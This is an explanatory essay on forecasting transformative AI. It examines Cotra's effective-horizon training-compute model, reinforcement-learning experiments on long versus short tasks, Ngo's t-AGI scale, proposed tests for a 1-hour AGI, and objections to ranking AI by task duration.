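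Horizon length can explain only part of the gap. With Cotra's central values for everything else, a total of 10³⁶ FLOP corresponds to an average horizon of about 43 subjective hours. Shortening the horizon to one second reduces the total to 6.5 × 10³⁰, still 65 times Kokotajlo's figure of 10²⁹. To reach that figure, the model would also have to be about ten times smaller or need much less data for its size. So Kokotajlo could have been right about long-horizon training and still have underestimated the computation.

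Earlier, two people debating Cotra's report had each put all the weight on short horizons in their own versions of her model, while also changing some other inputs. The first got a median date of 2041 for transformative AI, about ten years earlier than before, and the second got 2031. The second argued that the brain itself seems to have a horizon of around a second, because it is constantly updating. The first objected that horizon length describes the task and not the learning algorithm, which matches Cotra's definition. But the argument still raised the question of whether, if evolution has already done the slow part of the work, developers can benefit from it without repeating it, for instance by training on what people have written.

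### Why Cotra moved towards shorter horizons

Cotra had already moved partway toward Kokotajlo's position by the time he made his comparison. In 2022 she shortened her estimate of the horizon and reduced her estimate of the model's size, mainly because she now thought a less capable model would be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, since faster AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest. For example, if people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI that made the work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

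Programming is also unusually well suited to short-horizon training. AI developers can collect public code and companies' private code, record engineers as they type, and generate more examples with slightly smaller models. Most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the code, whereas a biology paper doesn't contain all the thinking and experimentation behind it. Cotra therefore expected coding models to speed up AI research massively before any model could learn new skills as efficiently as a person. These coding models would learn inefficiently and work on problems close to their training data.

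She had not concluded that meta-learning takes little compute. Some people pointed out that language models could translate a sentence after seeing two examples, but she replied that the models already knew both languages, and that a bilingual person would see at once what to do. She was also unimpressed that the program EfficientZero could work out the dynamics of a video game in a couple of hours of play, since she thought a person would understand them within about a minute. She wanted to see a model trained on many games learn to play an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours, or a model do well at language after reading only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime.

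Cotra also began to give significant weight to the simpler possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Her short band had a midpoint of 32 seconds, while predicting the next word has a horizon of about one second, so this cuts the required computation by a factor of about 30. She expected developers to add some reinforcement learning, but with many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining.

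One objection to this lower bar was that frontier AI research is often limited by computing power rather than by people, so replacing the people might speed it up less than Cotra supposed. If so, coding models could be very good at their jobs without causing the rapid progress that was supposed to make them transformative. This objection doesn't affect the case for training such models on short tasks, but it weakens the case that they would be enough for transformative AI.

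### What reasoning models and agents have shown

The reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026 use both kinds of training. Developers first pretrain a model on next-word prediction, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The reward may come only after the model has written pages of reasoning or made a long series of changes to a program.

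This second stage is an important part of training. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining. This might seem to support the view that training on long tasks would be necessary.

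But a developer can devote much of its computation to long attempts without lengthening the average horizon much. Suppose half of the computation goes into next-word prediction, with a horizon of one second, and the other half into hour-long attempts with a single reward at the end. Each attempt uses as much computation as 3,600 short examples. There are therefore 3,600 short examples for every attempt, and the average horizon is only two seconds. Even if the hour-long attempts used a hundred times as much computation as pretraining, the average would stay under two minutes, well within Cotra's short band. For a given number of examples, total computation rises in proportion to the average horizon, so an equal split only doubles it.

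With training of this kind, models became capable of long tasks fairly quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimate from early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. It warns against taking the number literally, because the test contained few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those were guesses. No developer had to run models through years of simulated life to achieve this. The people who expected short horizons have been closer to the truth on the narrower question of whether AI can do long tasks after training mostly on short ones.

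Their success is uneven in a way that fits Cotra's original concern with feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that the time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and says a gap of well over 100 times is plausible. Its author had expected a factor of about four. If models could extend skills from short tasks to any long task, ease of checking shouldn't matter so much.

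Easy checking may be only part of the explanation. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that models do well on the very longest tasks mainly because these are easy to split up and delegate, and only partly because developers can use reinforcement learning on them. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a giant team of people who each know little about the project. Cotra described building long work out of short steps in 2020. Success with that method leaves open how well models cope when a project can't be divided so neatly.

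Cotra's view that gradient descent learns inefficiently has held up well. *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that data is the main driver of AI progress and that models still train on far more of it than a person sees in a lifetime. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* expects that even the first AI to match people at AI research will be worse than they are at generalising and at learning from few examples, and will make up for it by thinking faster and running in more copies. That is close to the order of events Cotra predicted in 2022. If this forecast is right, her original mistake was to assume that a model has to learn like a person before it can have a transformative effect.

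The strongest remaining argument for long horizons comes from work in which people improve over months. *Timelines June 2025* (2025) describes more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rates the results five out of ten. These are short tasks that models ought to be best at. The main complaint was that the models didn't get better with practice as a person would. A human assistant who starts at the same level can learn an employer's taste, notice recurring mistakes, and be far more useful after six months. Training on millions of separate tasks doesn't obviously produce this ability, and if a model has to practise it directly, each training example could last for months. Developers might avoid this by having models keep good notes, or by retraining them often on their own recent work, but it's unclear how well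 these substitutes work.

Cotra told Filan in 2021 that results from a puzzle game like *Baba Is You* could change her mind about horizons in general. Good players of such a game might need an hour to solve a level, and they would get no score until they succeeded. If a model learned the game with much less computation than a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour implies, she would put far more weight on short horizons. She added that nobody had yet studied effective horizon length directly.

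## Whether training cost rises in proportion to the horizon

Cotra's formula multiplies training compute by the effective horizon length, H. A longer horizon clearly increases the compute needed for each round of feedback, but the formula also holds the number of rounds fixed, which needs evidence. Training compute is proportional to H only if a model needs about as many long attempts as short ones to learn equally difficult things. If it needs more long attempts, the formula underestimates the compute required.

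### Why delayed reward makes learning harder

A model might need more attempts because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a result. Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning with policy gradients. After each attempt, training makes every action in it more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that one wrong tool call in the third turn can lead training to penalize dozens of correct later actions just as much. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

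The undeserved praise and blame average out over many attempts. Suppose an attempt consists of h actions, and each adds a random amount with the same variance to the final score. The score then has h times the variance of a single action's contribution, so judging an action equally well takes h times as many examples of it. If all h actions exercise the same skill, one attempt already supplies h examples. The number of attempts then doesn't have to rise, and the cost rises in proportion to h, which is exactly Cotra's multiplier. If every action requires a different skill, the model needs h times as many attempts, each h times as long, and the cost rises with the square of h.

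### The digit-labelling experiment

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of spreading credit in this way. At each step, a network sees a random handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, and gets a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The reward comes at once and the next digit doesn't depend on the answer, so nothing about the task itself requires a long horizon. The researchers created one artificially, by having the training algorithm credit each reward to all earlier answers as well, multiplied by a discount rate γ for every step back. They set

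γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

and used ten values of the horizon h, from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero, and only the answer that earned the reward gets credit. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and an answer still gets half credit for a reward that comes 89 steps later. They trained networks of many sizes, from 1/64 to 8 times a default of about 4 million parameters, on about 34 million digits each.

Since the digits are independent, later rewards have nothing to do with an earlier answer and add only noise to its credit. The variance of this noise is γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … times the variance of one reward, and the sum works out to (h + 1/h − 2)/4. This leads to Hilton and colleagues' Proposition 1, for which they give a proof sketch: the covariance matrix of the policy gradient, a measure of how noisy each update to the network is, is approximately

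Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π reflects the noise from spreading credit. Both depend on the network's current parameters but not on h. The second term is zero at h = 1, and the bracket is about 254 at h = 256. Apart from the small 1/h term, the noise therefore rises linearly with h from a starting point above zero. Training on c times as many examples per update offsets a c-fold increase in noise, so the number of digits needed to reach a given accuracy should also rise linearly with h.

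The number of digits needed for 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with h, although the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At very short horizons, the number fell as h increased, and Hilton and colleagues suspected that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

The fixed part of the training computation was large in this experiment. The fitted equations give the amount of computation at which each network size is the best choice. For a network of about a million parameters, this amount is about five times larger at h = 256 than at h = 1, whereas it would be 256 times larger if it were proportional to h. For the smallest network, it roughly doubles. If computation rises linearly with h, a fivefold increase means that the fixed part equals the computation added by about 65 steps of horizon, so the total would become roughly proportional to h only at horizons of several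 hundred steps. These figures are rough, because the researchers warned against relying on the precise values of their fits.

Cotra's forecast also depends on how quickly training compute grows with model size. Hilton and colleagues found that the best network size rises as a power of the available compute, and concluded that the horizon mostly changes the coefficient of this law, not its exponent. If so, a longer horizon multiplies the compute needed by the same factor for networks of every size. The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but they attributed this to under-training. At long horizons, the larger networks had not trained long enough to reach their most compute-efficient point, so the exponents there were probably underestimates.

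That explanation is plausible, but the estimate of training compute depends heavily on it. Cotra's transformative model has about 100 million times as many parameters as the networks in the experiment. If the fall in the exponent were real, moving to a model of that size would multiply the extra training compute needed for the longer horizon by a further factor of about 160.

Hilton and colleagues wrote that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis. For a given task, training cost eventually rises in proportion to the horizon, but only once the part of the cost that doesn't depend on the horizon becomes negligible, and they did not know whether this happens on realistic tasks. They also found that a network of a given size has to train about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 than on digits with h = 1, and they thought a difference in horizon might explain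 much of this. The exponents across their environments ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, which includes the values other researchers had found for predicting text and images. However, they considered their measurements too uncertain for a forecast that extrapolates as far as Cotra's.

If the fixed part is equally small on real tasks, it hardly matters at horizons of hours or months, and the experiment supports treating the horizon as a multiplier. But Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon without making the task harder. The network never had to explore, and success did not become rarer as h rose. They left for later work the other factors Cotra included in H, such as noisy or infrequent rewards, and noted that these could change the exponent as well as the coefficient.

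### How many episodes a long task requires in theory

In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues disproved a 2018 conjecture by the theorists Jiang and Agarwal that the number of episodes needed to learn a task must rise at least as a power of the episodes' length. They constructed an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only with powers of the logarithm of the length. The logarithm quadruples when the length rises from 10 steps to 10,000.

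This bound applies to the number of episodes, but computation depends on the number of steps. An episode of 10,000 steps contains a thousand times as many steps as one of 10, so even under this bound the total rises slightly faster than the horizon. The result therefore doesn't undermine Cotra's multiplier. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a minimum that rises as a power of the horizon, but it counts single steps in a simulator, so the two results don't conflict.

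The other assumptions limit the theorem's use in forecasting. Wang and colleagues cap the total reward at 1 per episode, so a given error is equally serious in a short task and a long one. They also assume a finite number of possible situations, or states, and their bound grows with roughly the fifth power of that number. For a language model, the state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, so the bound is useless in practice. Longer tasks usually involve more states too, so the horizon can affect the amount of training needed through the number of states, even if its direct effect is small. The algorithm also has to evaluate a set of candidate strategies that grows exponentially with the number of states, so it can save episodes but still require an impossible amount of computation.

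Some methods do much worse than they would if a longer horizon only multiplied the training required. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on fixed records of behaviour containing up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving a series of cubes. Larger networks didn't solve the problem, but shortening the horizon helped considerably. One reason for the failures is that several of these methods estimate the value of a situation from their own estimate for the next one, so errors build up over a long chain. Policy gradients with a reward at the end don't chain estimates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

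(Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "effective horizon" for other quantities, such as the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps over which discounted rewards still matter or the number of steps across which a method chains its value estimates, and *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) uses "effective training horizon" for a length of training example that is long enough to be useful without being wasteful.)

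### Information per episode

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord assessed the cost of long episodes by counting the bits of information a model gets per token. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In pretraining, each token gives a model up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits once the model can predict much of the text. A task that the model either passes or fails gives at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt lasts. The reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed that a model writes a million tokens, which gives it less than a millionth of a bit per token.

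One bit is also the maximum, reached only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average result provides only about 0.08 bits, because failure is already expected.

If learning a task takes a fixed number of bits, Ord's argument implies that the horizon multiplies the compute needed for training, because each bit takes more compute to obtain when attempts are longer. He called his figures upper limits on what a model could learn. He noted that scoring partial success could provide more information, and that a bit about whether the work succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. His best guess was that reinforcement learning would still produce great skill at the tasks developers chose to train on, but less of the broad ability that comes from pretraining.

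*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes the speed of reinforcement learning to the value of its few bits, which all concern the task itself, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes ten are enough for a clear gain. This works only when a strong pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour. So few bits could not teach a model language from scratch.

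*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a training run in which agents learned from very little reward information. The agents operated simulated everyday apps in a test called AppWorld and took an average of 42.5 turns per attempt. Training used 259,200 attempts, 3.5 billion tokens and about 2,690 GPU-hours, with rewards based only on the outcome of each attempt. If each outcome was a pass or a fail, the rewards gave the agents at most 32 kilobytes of information.

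This is a good reply to the comparison between reinforcement learning and pretraining, but a weaker one to the comparison that matters for H, between reinforcement learning on short tasks and on long ones. The bits are about the task in both cases, and getting them still takes more compute when the attempts are longer.

### When success becomes rare

The model may also almost never succeed at a long task, in which case the training cost can rise much faster than the task's length. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks made up of n sub-problems, where the model solves each with probability p and is rewarded only if it solves them all. The signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is then proportional to pⁿᐟ², so the number of attempts needed for a reliable update is proportional to 1/pⁿ. With p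 = 0.8, going from 8 sub-problems to 24 takes about 36 times as many attempts, and each is three times as long. The cost therefore rises by a factor of more than 100, whereas scaling by length alone would give a factor of 3.

Their experiments with small Qwen3 language models fit this pattern. The table shows the models' success rates on artificial maths problems with solutions of different lengths, after training on 400 million tokens.

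| Training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Reward for progress in each segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Rewarding progress did not improve performance on the shortest problems but greatly improved it on the longer ones. This method requires a worked solution to compare the model's reasoning with, and developers won't have one for every task.

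These results are consistent with Cotra's definition of H. When success is rare, it takes more data to tell whether a change helped, so H rises faster than task length. Partial credit lowers H. Substituting task length for H in the formula would therefore be a mistake.

Developers can also avoid much of the extra training by starting with short tasks. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, chained simple maths problems so that each answer fed into the next question. Training a small model only on chains of five did not improve its results on long chains. When they increased the length in stages, its accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, and on chains of four from 6.7% to 18.8%. Each stage made success at the next length common enough for the model to learn from. In their theoretical analysis, this reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in the length to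 polynomial.

Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 69% of chains of two, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that for longer chains it also had to learn to keep track of intermediate results, a skill that single problems don't teach. So longer tasks take more training compute partly because the model has more to learn, and Cotra's formula doesn't attribute that part to H.

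Agent developers use similar schedules. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent that starts training with a small limit on tool calls, which gradually rises to 75 turns, because extra turns early on mostly prolong failed attempts. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, found that success rises with the number of turns an agent may take and then levels off, while training cost keeps growing linearly. By adjusting the turn limit to the length of the agent's successful attempts, they saved up to 25% of the tokens in each training step.

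## t-AGI: AI compared with experts who have limited time

Cotra's horizon is a property of a training problem, whereas Ngo's t-AGI scale ranks finished systems, regardless of how they were trained. The simplest earlier rule of this kind came from Andrew Ng, who then led AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016), he told executives that AI can probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

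The rule suited the AI of 2016. Ng wrote that almost all recent progress had come from supervised learning, which needs a huge number of labelled examples. People can label examples cheaply if each takes less than a second. Ng also warned that such tasks often belong to a larger business process. In a talk quoted in *AI is the new electricity*, he called the rule "highly imperfect" but extended it to the job of a security guard watching a video feed. The guard makes many one-second judgments in a row, so Ng thought AI could automate much of the job.

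For language models, Ng switched to another rule of thumb. *What LLMs can and cannot do* suggests asking whether a fresh college graduate could do the task from the prompt alone, with no training in the business and no memory of earlier requests. This rule limits the person's knowledge instead of their time. Ngo kept the time limit but let it vary.

### The definition, part by part

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

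Ngo doesn't list the cognitive tasks or say how much each should count. A commenter on the post asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The definition gives an answer once the list of tasks is fixed. Suppose there are five tasks, and the longest time limits at which the system still beats most experts are a second, ten minutes, an hour, a day and a month. If the experts get an hour, the system wins on three of the five tasks, so it is a 1-hour AGI. If they get any longer, it wins on at most two. Its t is the median of the five limits, so t would stay the same if the system's best result improved from a month to a year.

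It is less clear whether the list of tasks should change with t. Read literally, the definition uses the same tasks at every time limit. But an expert who has one second to write an operating system produces nothing, so almost any program would win. Ngo's own examples instead match each limit with tasks that people can reasonably do in that time. This makes the short limits meaningful, but it means that a 1-hour AGI might not be a 1-minute AGI. A system could beat experts at hour-long legal opinions and lose to them at minute-long picture puzzles. This can't happen on the literal reading, because experts do no better at the same tasks with less time. Kokotajlo avoided the problem with a stricter reading, in which the system must be able to do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of length t or less.

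Ngo chose experts because laypeople have little experience with most tasks. It isn't clear what it would mean to beat "most humans" at chess or programming, and Ngo didn't think it would be very relevant. Ngo also doubted that the exact threshold among experts would make much difference. One reader took both uses of "most" in the definition to mean 50%, which is the natural reading. On that reading, a system can qualify while losing to the best people in every field. The time limit covers only the time an expert spends on the task, so a grandmaster with one second to choose a move still benefits from years of practice.

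In defining t-AGI, Ngo doesn't specify whether a month includes nights and weekends. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, METR interprets his month as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock.

The AI has no time limit. Ngo deliberately left open how many copies of it run and for how long, and suggested that a principled measure might be the fraction of the world's computing power that the task takes. But Ngo expected that in most cases the hard part would be doing the task at all, and that a system able to do it would almost always need only a negligible share of that computing power.

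*What is the t-AGI framework?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, misapplies Ngo's rule by giving both the system and the expert one second in its example of a 1-second AGI. Under that version, a model that reasons for thirty seconds before answering a trivia question would fail, however good its answers were. It could pass under Ngo's rule, which limits only the expert's time. The same is true of a system that takes three days to write a better report than an expert can write in one day.

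### From one second to one year

Ngo illustrated the scale with six time limits. The working times in the table are based on an eight-hour day, METR's 167-hour month and a 2,000-hour year.

| Limit for the experts | Working time | Tasks at which the system would have to beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
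| 1 minute | 60 seconds | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | 3,600 seconds | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | 28,800 seconds | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | about 600,000 seconds | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making novel scientific discoveries |
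| 1 year | 7.2 million seconds | Basically everything |

The steps between time limits are uneven, since an hour is 60 times as long as a minute but a working day is only eight times as long as an hour. Ngo places most white-collar tasks in the one-hour group, so a 1-hour AGI would be very useful.

As tasks lengthen from one minute to one month, the kind of work changes. For a one-minute task, a person needs little beyond the question, common sense and perhaps a quick search. An exam or a diagnosis takes many steps, but someone else still sets the problem. In a day-long task, people often have to act, see what happens and change their plans. A negotiator finds out what the other side will accept only by making offers, and a scientist has to run an experiment before interpreting the results. Over a month, a startup founder also has to decide which problems to work on, and may learn in the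 third week that a decision made in the first was wrong.

People can also learn more when they have more time. In Ngo's examples, they can learn the rules of a new game in an hour, become proficient at it in a day, and become proficient in a new field in a month. To compete with them over longer periods, a system has to be good at learning as it works.

A year before publishing the scale, Ngo told Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that general intelligence could mean coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, or acting coherently for days, weeks or months. Ngo thought these abilities were closely related. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but it needs something more flexible when the task is long, the environment is unfamiliar or there is very little data. This is the best reason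 to treat duration as a measure of generality as well as stamina.

A longer time limit can also mean a higher standard for the same material, rather than more material. Ngo expected AI to summarise long books passably soon, because a slightly worse summary is still useful. He expected it to take significantly longer for AI to beat the summary that a median expert could write in a month, since that expert would work out how the book's ideas relate to one another.

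### Longer projects and larger groups

The scale stops at a year because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. Ngo's example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took much longer than a year. He claims that someone can do most parts of such a project without knowing all the rest, though knowing it often helps. A system that beats experts at every year-long part should then be able to do the whole. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building one stage at a time, first programming the website, then raising money, then hiring. Some long undertakings are harder to divide, and one commenter gave the examples of learning higher mathematics from scratch and becoming a surgeon.

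Ngo added the number of people to the scale to describe systems that are better than any one person. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. Even with n = 1, this is a higher standard than t-AGI, because the system has to beat every individual and not just most experts. Ngo expected systems to meet this standard first on short tasks, so that a 100-minute AGI would already be far better than any human at one-minute tasks.

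Adding people to a task is different from adding time. If 250 people work for a day, they put in about as many hours as one person does in a year. They can read 250 reports at once, but they can't run twenty week-long experiments that each depend on the last. A (1 day, 250)-AGI and a (1 year, 1)-AGI would therefore have to outperform experts at different kinds of work.

Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outperforms what all of humanity could do by working together for a year. The year is the humans' time limit, and the system could finish in an afternoon, although the AISafety.info explainer describes it as taking a year to outperform humanity. A commenter noted that nobody could hold such a contest, but the definition still gives some idea of how far a superintelligence would be beyond a system that is merely better than most experts.

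### Why Ngo expected t to rise gradually

Ngo told Filan in 2022 that AGI was a matter of degree. He expected systems to first do a wide range of tasks better than people over five minutes, an hour or possibly a day. Only later would they manage strategically important work that takes six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company.

One is that staying coherent over time is very hard. People still struggle with it, even though Ngo assumed evolution had optimised them heavily for it. A commenter doubted that early humans needed to stay coherent for more than a day. If they didn't, human difficulty with long projects is weaker evidence that the problem is hard for machines. Another replied that even before farming, people had to plan many months ahead to choose where to live and hunt.

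Ngo also thought that long episodes leave a language model working from text unlike its training data. A model chooses each new word partly based on what it has already written. That text still resembles published writing after a few sentences, but after hours of work it may contain thousands of the model's own notes, commands and mistakes, and few training documents look like that. The model's training prepares it poorly to continue from there, and any new mistakes become part of the text it works from next.

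Practice on long tasks also takes a lot of real time. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that when a model has to learn from, say, 100 million data points, it is surprisingly often best to process 100,000 of them in parallel and make only 1,000 adjustments in sequence. Those 1,000 rounds take about six weeks if each data point takes an hour of real time, almost three years if each takes a day, and 83 years if each takes a month. A developer can shorten the wait when the task happens entirely inside a computer, since the model can work faster than a person, but not when the model has to wait for customers, laboratory cultures or courts. There may also be too few tasks to practise on. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody could make an AI finish a billion different video games, because that many don't exist.

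(Ngo mentioned possible weaknesses in the network designs of 2023 as well, but gave them little weight and expected researchers to fix them.)

### How Cotra's training cost became a premise about capability

Ngo's remaining reason, for which the post cites Cotra's report, is that training on long tasks takes more computation. This supports a prediction about which tasks AI will master first only if AI must train on long examples to learn long tasks, and if computation becomes affordable slowly enough for the extra cost to cause a noticeable delay.

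If both are true, and the effective horizon length equals the length of the task, training a model for month-long tasks takes about 10,000 times as much computation as training one for one-minute tasks, because a month of work is about 10,000 times as long as a minute. Cotra's rates of progress imply that each tenfold increase in required computation adds four years if budgets stay flat, so month-long tasks would come sixteen years after one-minute tasks. Growing budgets would shorten the gap.

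The calculation also gives a reason for t to rise at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase in t multiplies the computation needed for training by ten, and if the computation developers can afford grows exponentially, each tenfold increase takes the same number of years. Ngo similarly told Filan that each order of magnitude should be roughly as hard as the one before. Going from week-long to two-month tasks should therefore be only slightly harder than going from day-long to week-long tasks. Ngo offered this as a feeling and didn't derive it from Cotra's formula, but said in the same interview that they deferred to Cotra's report to a significant extent on when AGI would arrive.

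Ngo's argument about real time and the one about computation both assume that a model has to practise on long tasks to learn to do them. Cotra left open whether this is true, and developers have since produced models that can do many hours of software work after training mostly on short examples, which undermines both arguments. The arguments from coherence and from unfamiliar situations don't depend on this assumption. They are stronger if models train mostly on short tasks, since long tasks are then more unfamiliar.

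Ngo's reason for stopping at a year also implies that the steady rate could not last indefinitely. If people can divide any longer project into year-long parts, going from one year to ten should take hardly any new ability. The AI Futures Project concludes that progress in task length may speed up. It expects AI to need more new skills to go from one second to one day than from one year to a hundred thousand years, though task length grows by a factor of about 100,000 in both cases.

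Steady progress in t might not feel gradual to the rest of the world. Ngo thought the ramp-up would be noticeable but could be over within a couple of years. He also agreed, when Filan asked, that a system that could plan a year ahead might matter far more than rivals that could plan only a month or two ahead.

### Testing whether a system is a 1-hour AGI

In May 2023, Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs but did not describe a test. To test for 1-hour AGI, a tester could draw 200 tasks at random from a broad list of mental work that suits a one-hour limit, including legal opinions, diagnoses, exam papers, short articles and online errands. For each task, 20 experts in that kind of work would get an hour, while the system would get the same instructions and as much time as it needs. Judges would compare the results without knowing who produced them. The system would win a task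 if it beat at least 11 of the 20 experts, and it would be a 1-hour AGI if it would win most of the tasks on the full list.

If the system wins on 130 of the 200 tasks, or 65%, that is good evidence that it is a 1-hour AGI. The margin of error from chance with 200 tasks is about seven percentage points, so 110 wins, or 55%, would be inconclusive. Only 80 wins would be good evidence that the system is not a 1-hour AGI, at least for that list of tasks.

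Counting individual comparisons instead of tasks can give the wrong answer. A system that beats all 20 experts on 40% of the tasks and 9 of them on each of the others wins 67% of all comparisons, but it doesn't qualify because it beats most experts on only 40% of the tasks. A system that beats 11 of the 20 experts on 102 of the tasks and nobody on the other 98 does qualify on this sample, although it wins only 28% of the comparisons.

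The system could still qualify if it were very bad at therapy, lost to the best lawyer in the group, took six hours over each task, or failed at everything that takes people a day. Perfect exam results or a one-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks would not be enough to show that it qualifies, because exams and software tasks cover too little of people's cognitive work.

The result depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. A list with many exams would favour language models, while one based on how office workers spend their time would include more tasks that involve other people. The AISafety.info explainer acknowledges that there is no consensus on which tasks to use. The tester should also keep the tasks secret because, as Ng (2026) points out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, developers tune their models at least indirectly to any test set they can see in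 advance.

In Ng's own proposal, the Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of remote work instead of using a fixed list, and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the AI might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The work takes far longer than the tasks in Ng's one-second rule of ten years earlier, and the test covers learning on the job, which an hour-long exam mostly misses. But each trial covers only one job, so testing whether a system beats experts on most cognitive tasks would require a great many judges and days.

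## Objections and hard cases for ranking AI by task duration

Ngo's scale and METR's time horizon are both based on the assumption that the longer a task takes people, the harder it generally is for AI. Critics started looking for exceptions as soon as Ngo published the scale.

### Quick answers that take years of preparation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and physicist by training, raised an objection in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. The string theorist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second that no AI of 2023 could answer at all, because he has thought about the subject for decades. A chess grandmaster who looks at a board for one second could beat GPT-4. By the time limit alone, these are one-second tasks, yet Ngo considered the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs.

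Byrnes had seen the same thing in his own work. He once spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Nothing much like it existed on the internet, so he had to develop his own concepts for how the parts of the design affected one another. Afterwards, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he needed only a second to list the consequences and some ways of dealing with them, even if nobody had asked before. He could answer that quickly because he had already done the hard part, which was learning how the design worked.

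Byrnes preferred to rank tasks by how much training they require, an idea he took from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a smart recent graduate who knows nothing about the field. Byrnes replaced the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet, as a language model more or less has. Ngo objected that a graduate needs no training for many things AI couldn't do in 2023, such as finishing a long video game or spending a month planning an event.

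Ngo thought the answer for lidar depended on the task. If the task is to spend a month on original lidar research, his scale already predicts that it will take a 1-month AGI. If it is to answer the specific questions that one expert has been studying, the comparison is overfitted to that expert, and GPT-4 probably knew things about lidar in general that the expert didn't. Byrnes replied that choosing what to study is itself an important human ability. Witten could pose a string theory question that no AI could answer and then answer it himself, without anyone cherry-picking the question for him. Ngo pointed out that an AI could also pose a maths problem that no person could solve in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, since a person might solve the problem with more time, while GPT-4 would not get the string theory question right in a thousand years. But Ngo's definition sets a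 time limit only for people.

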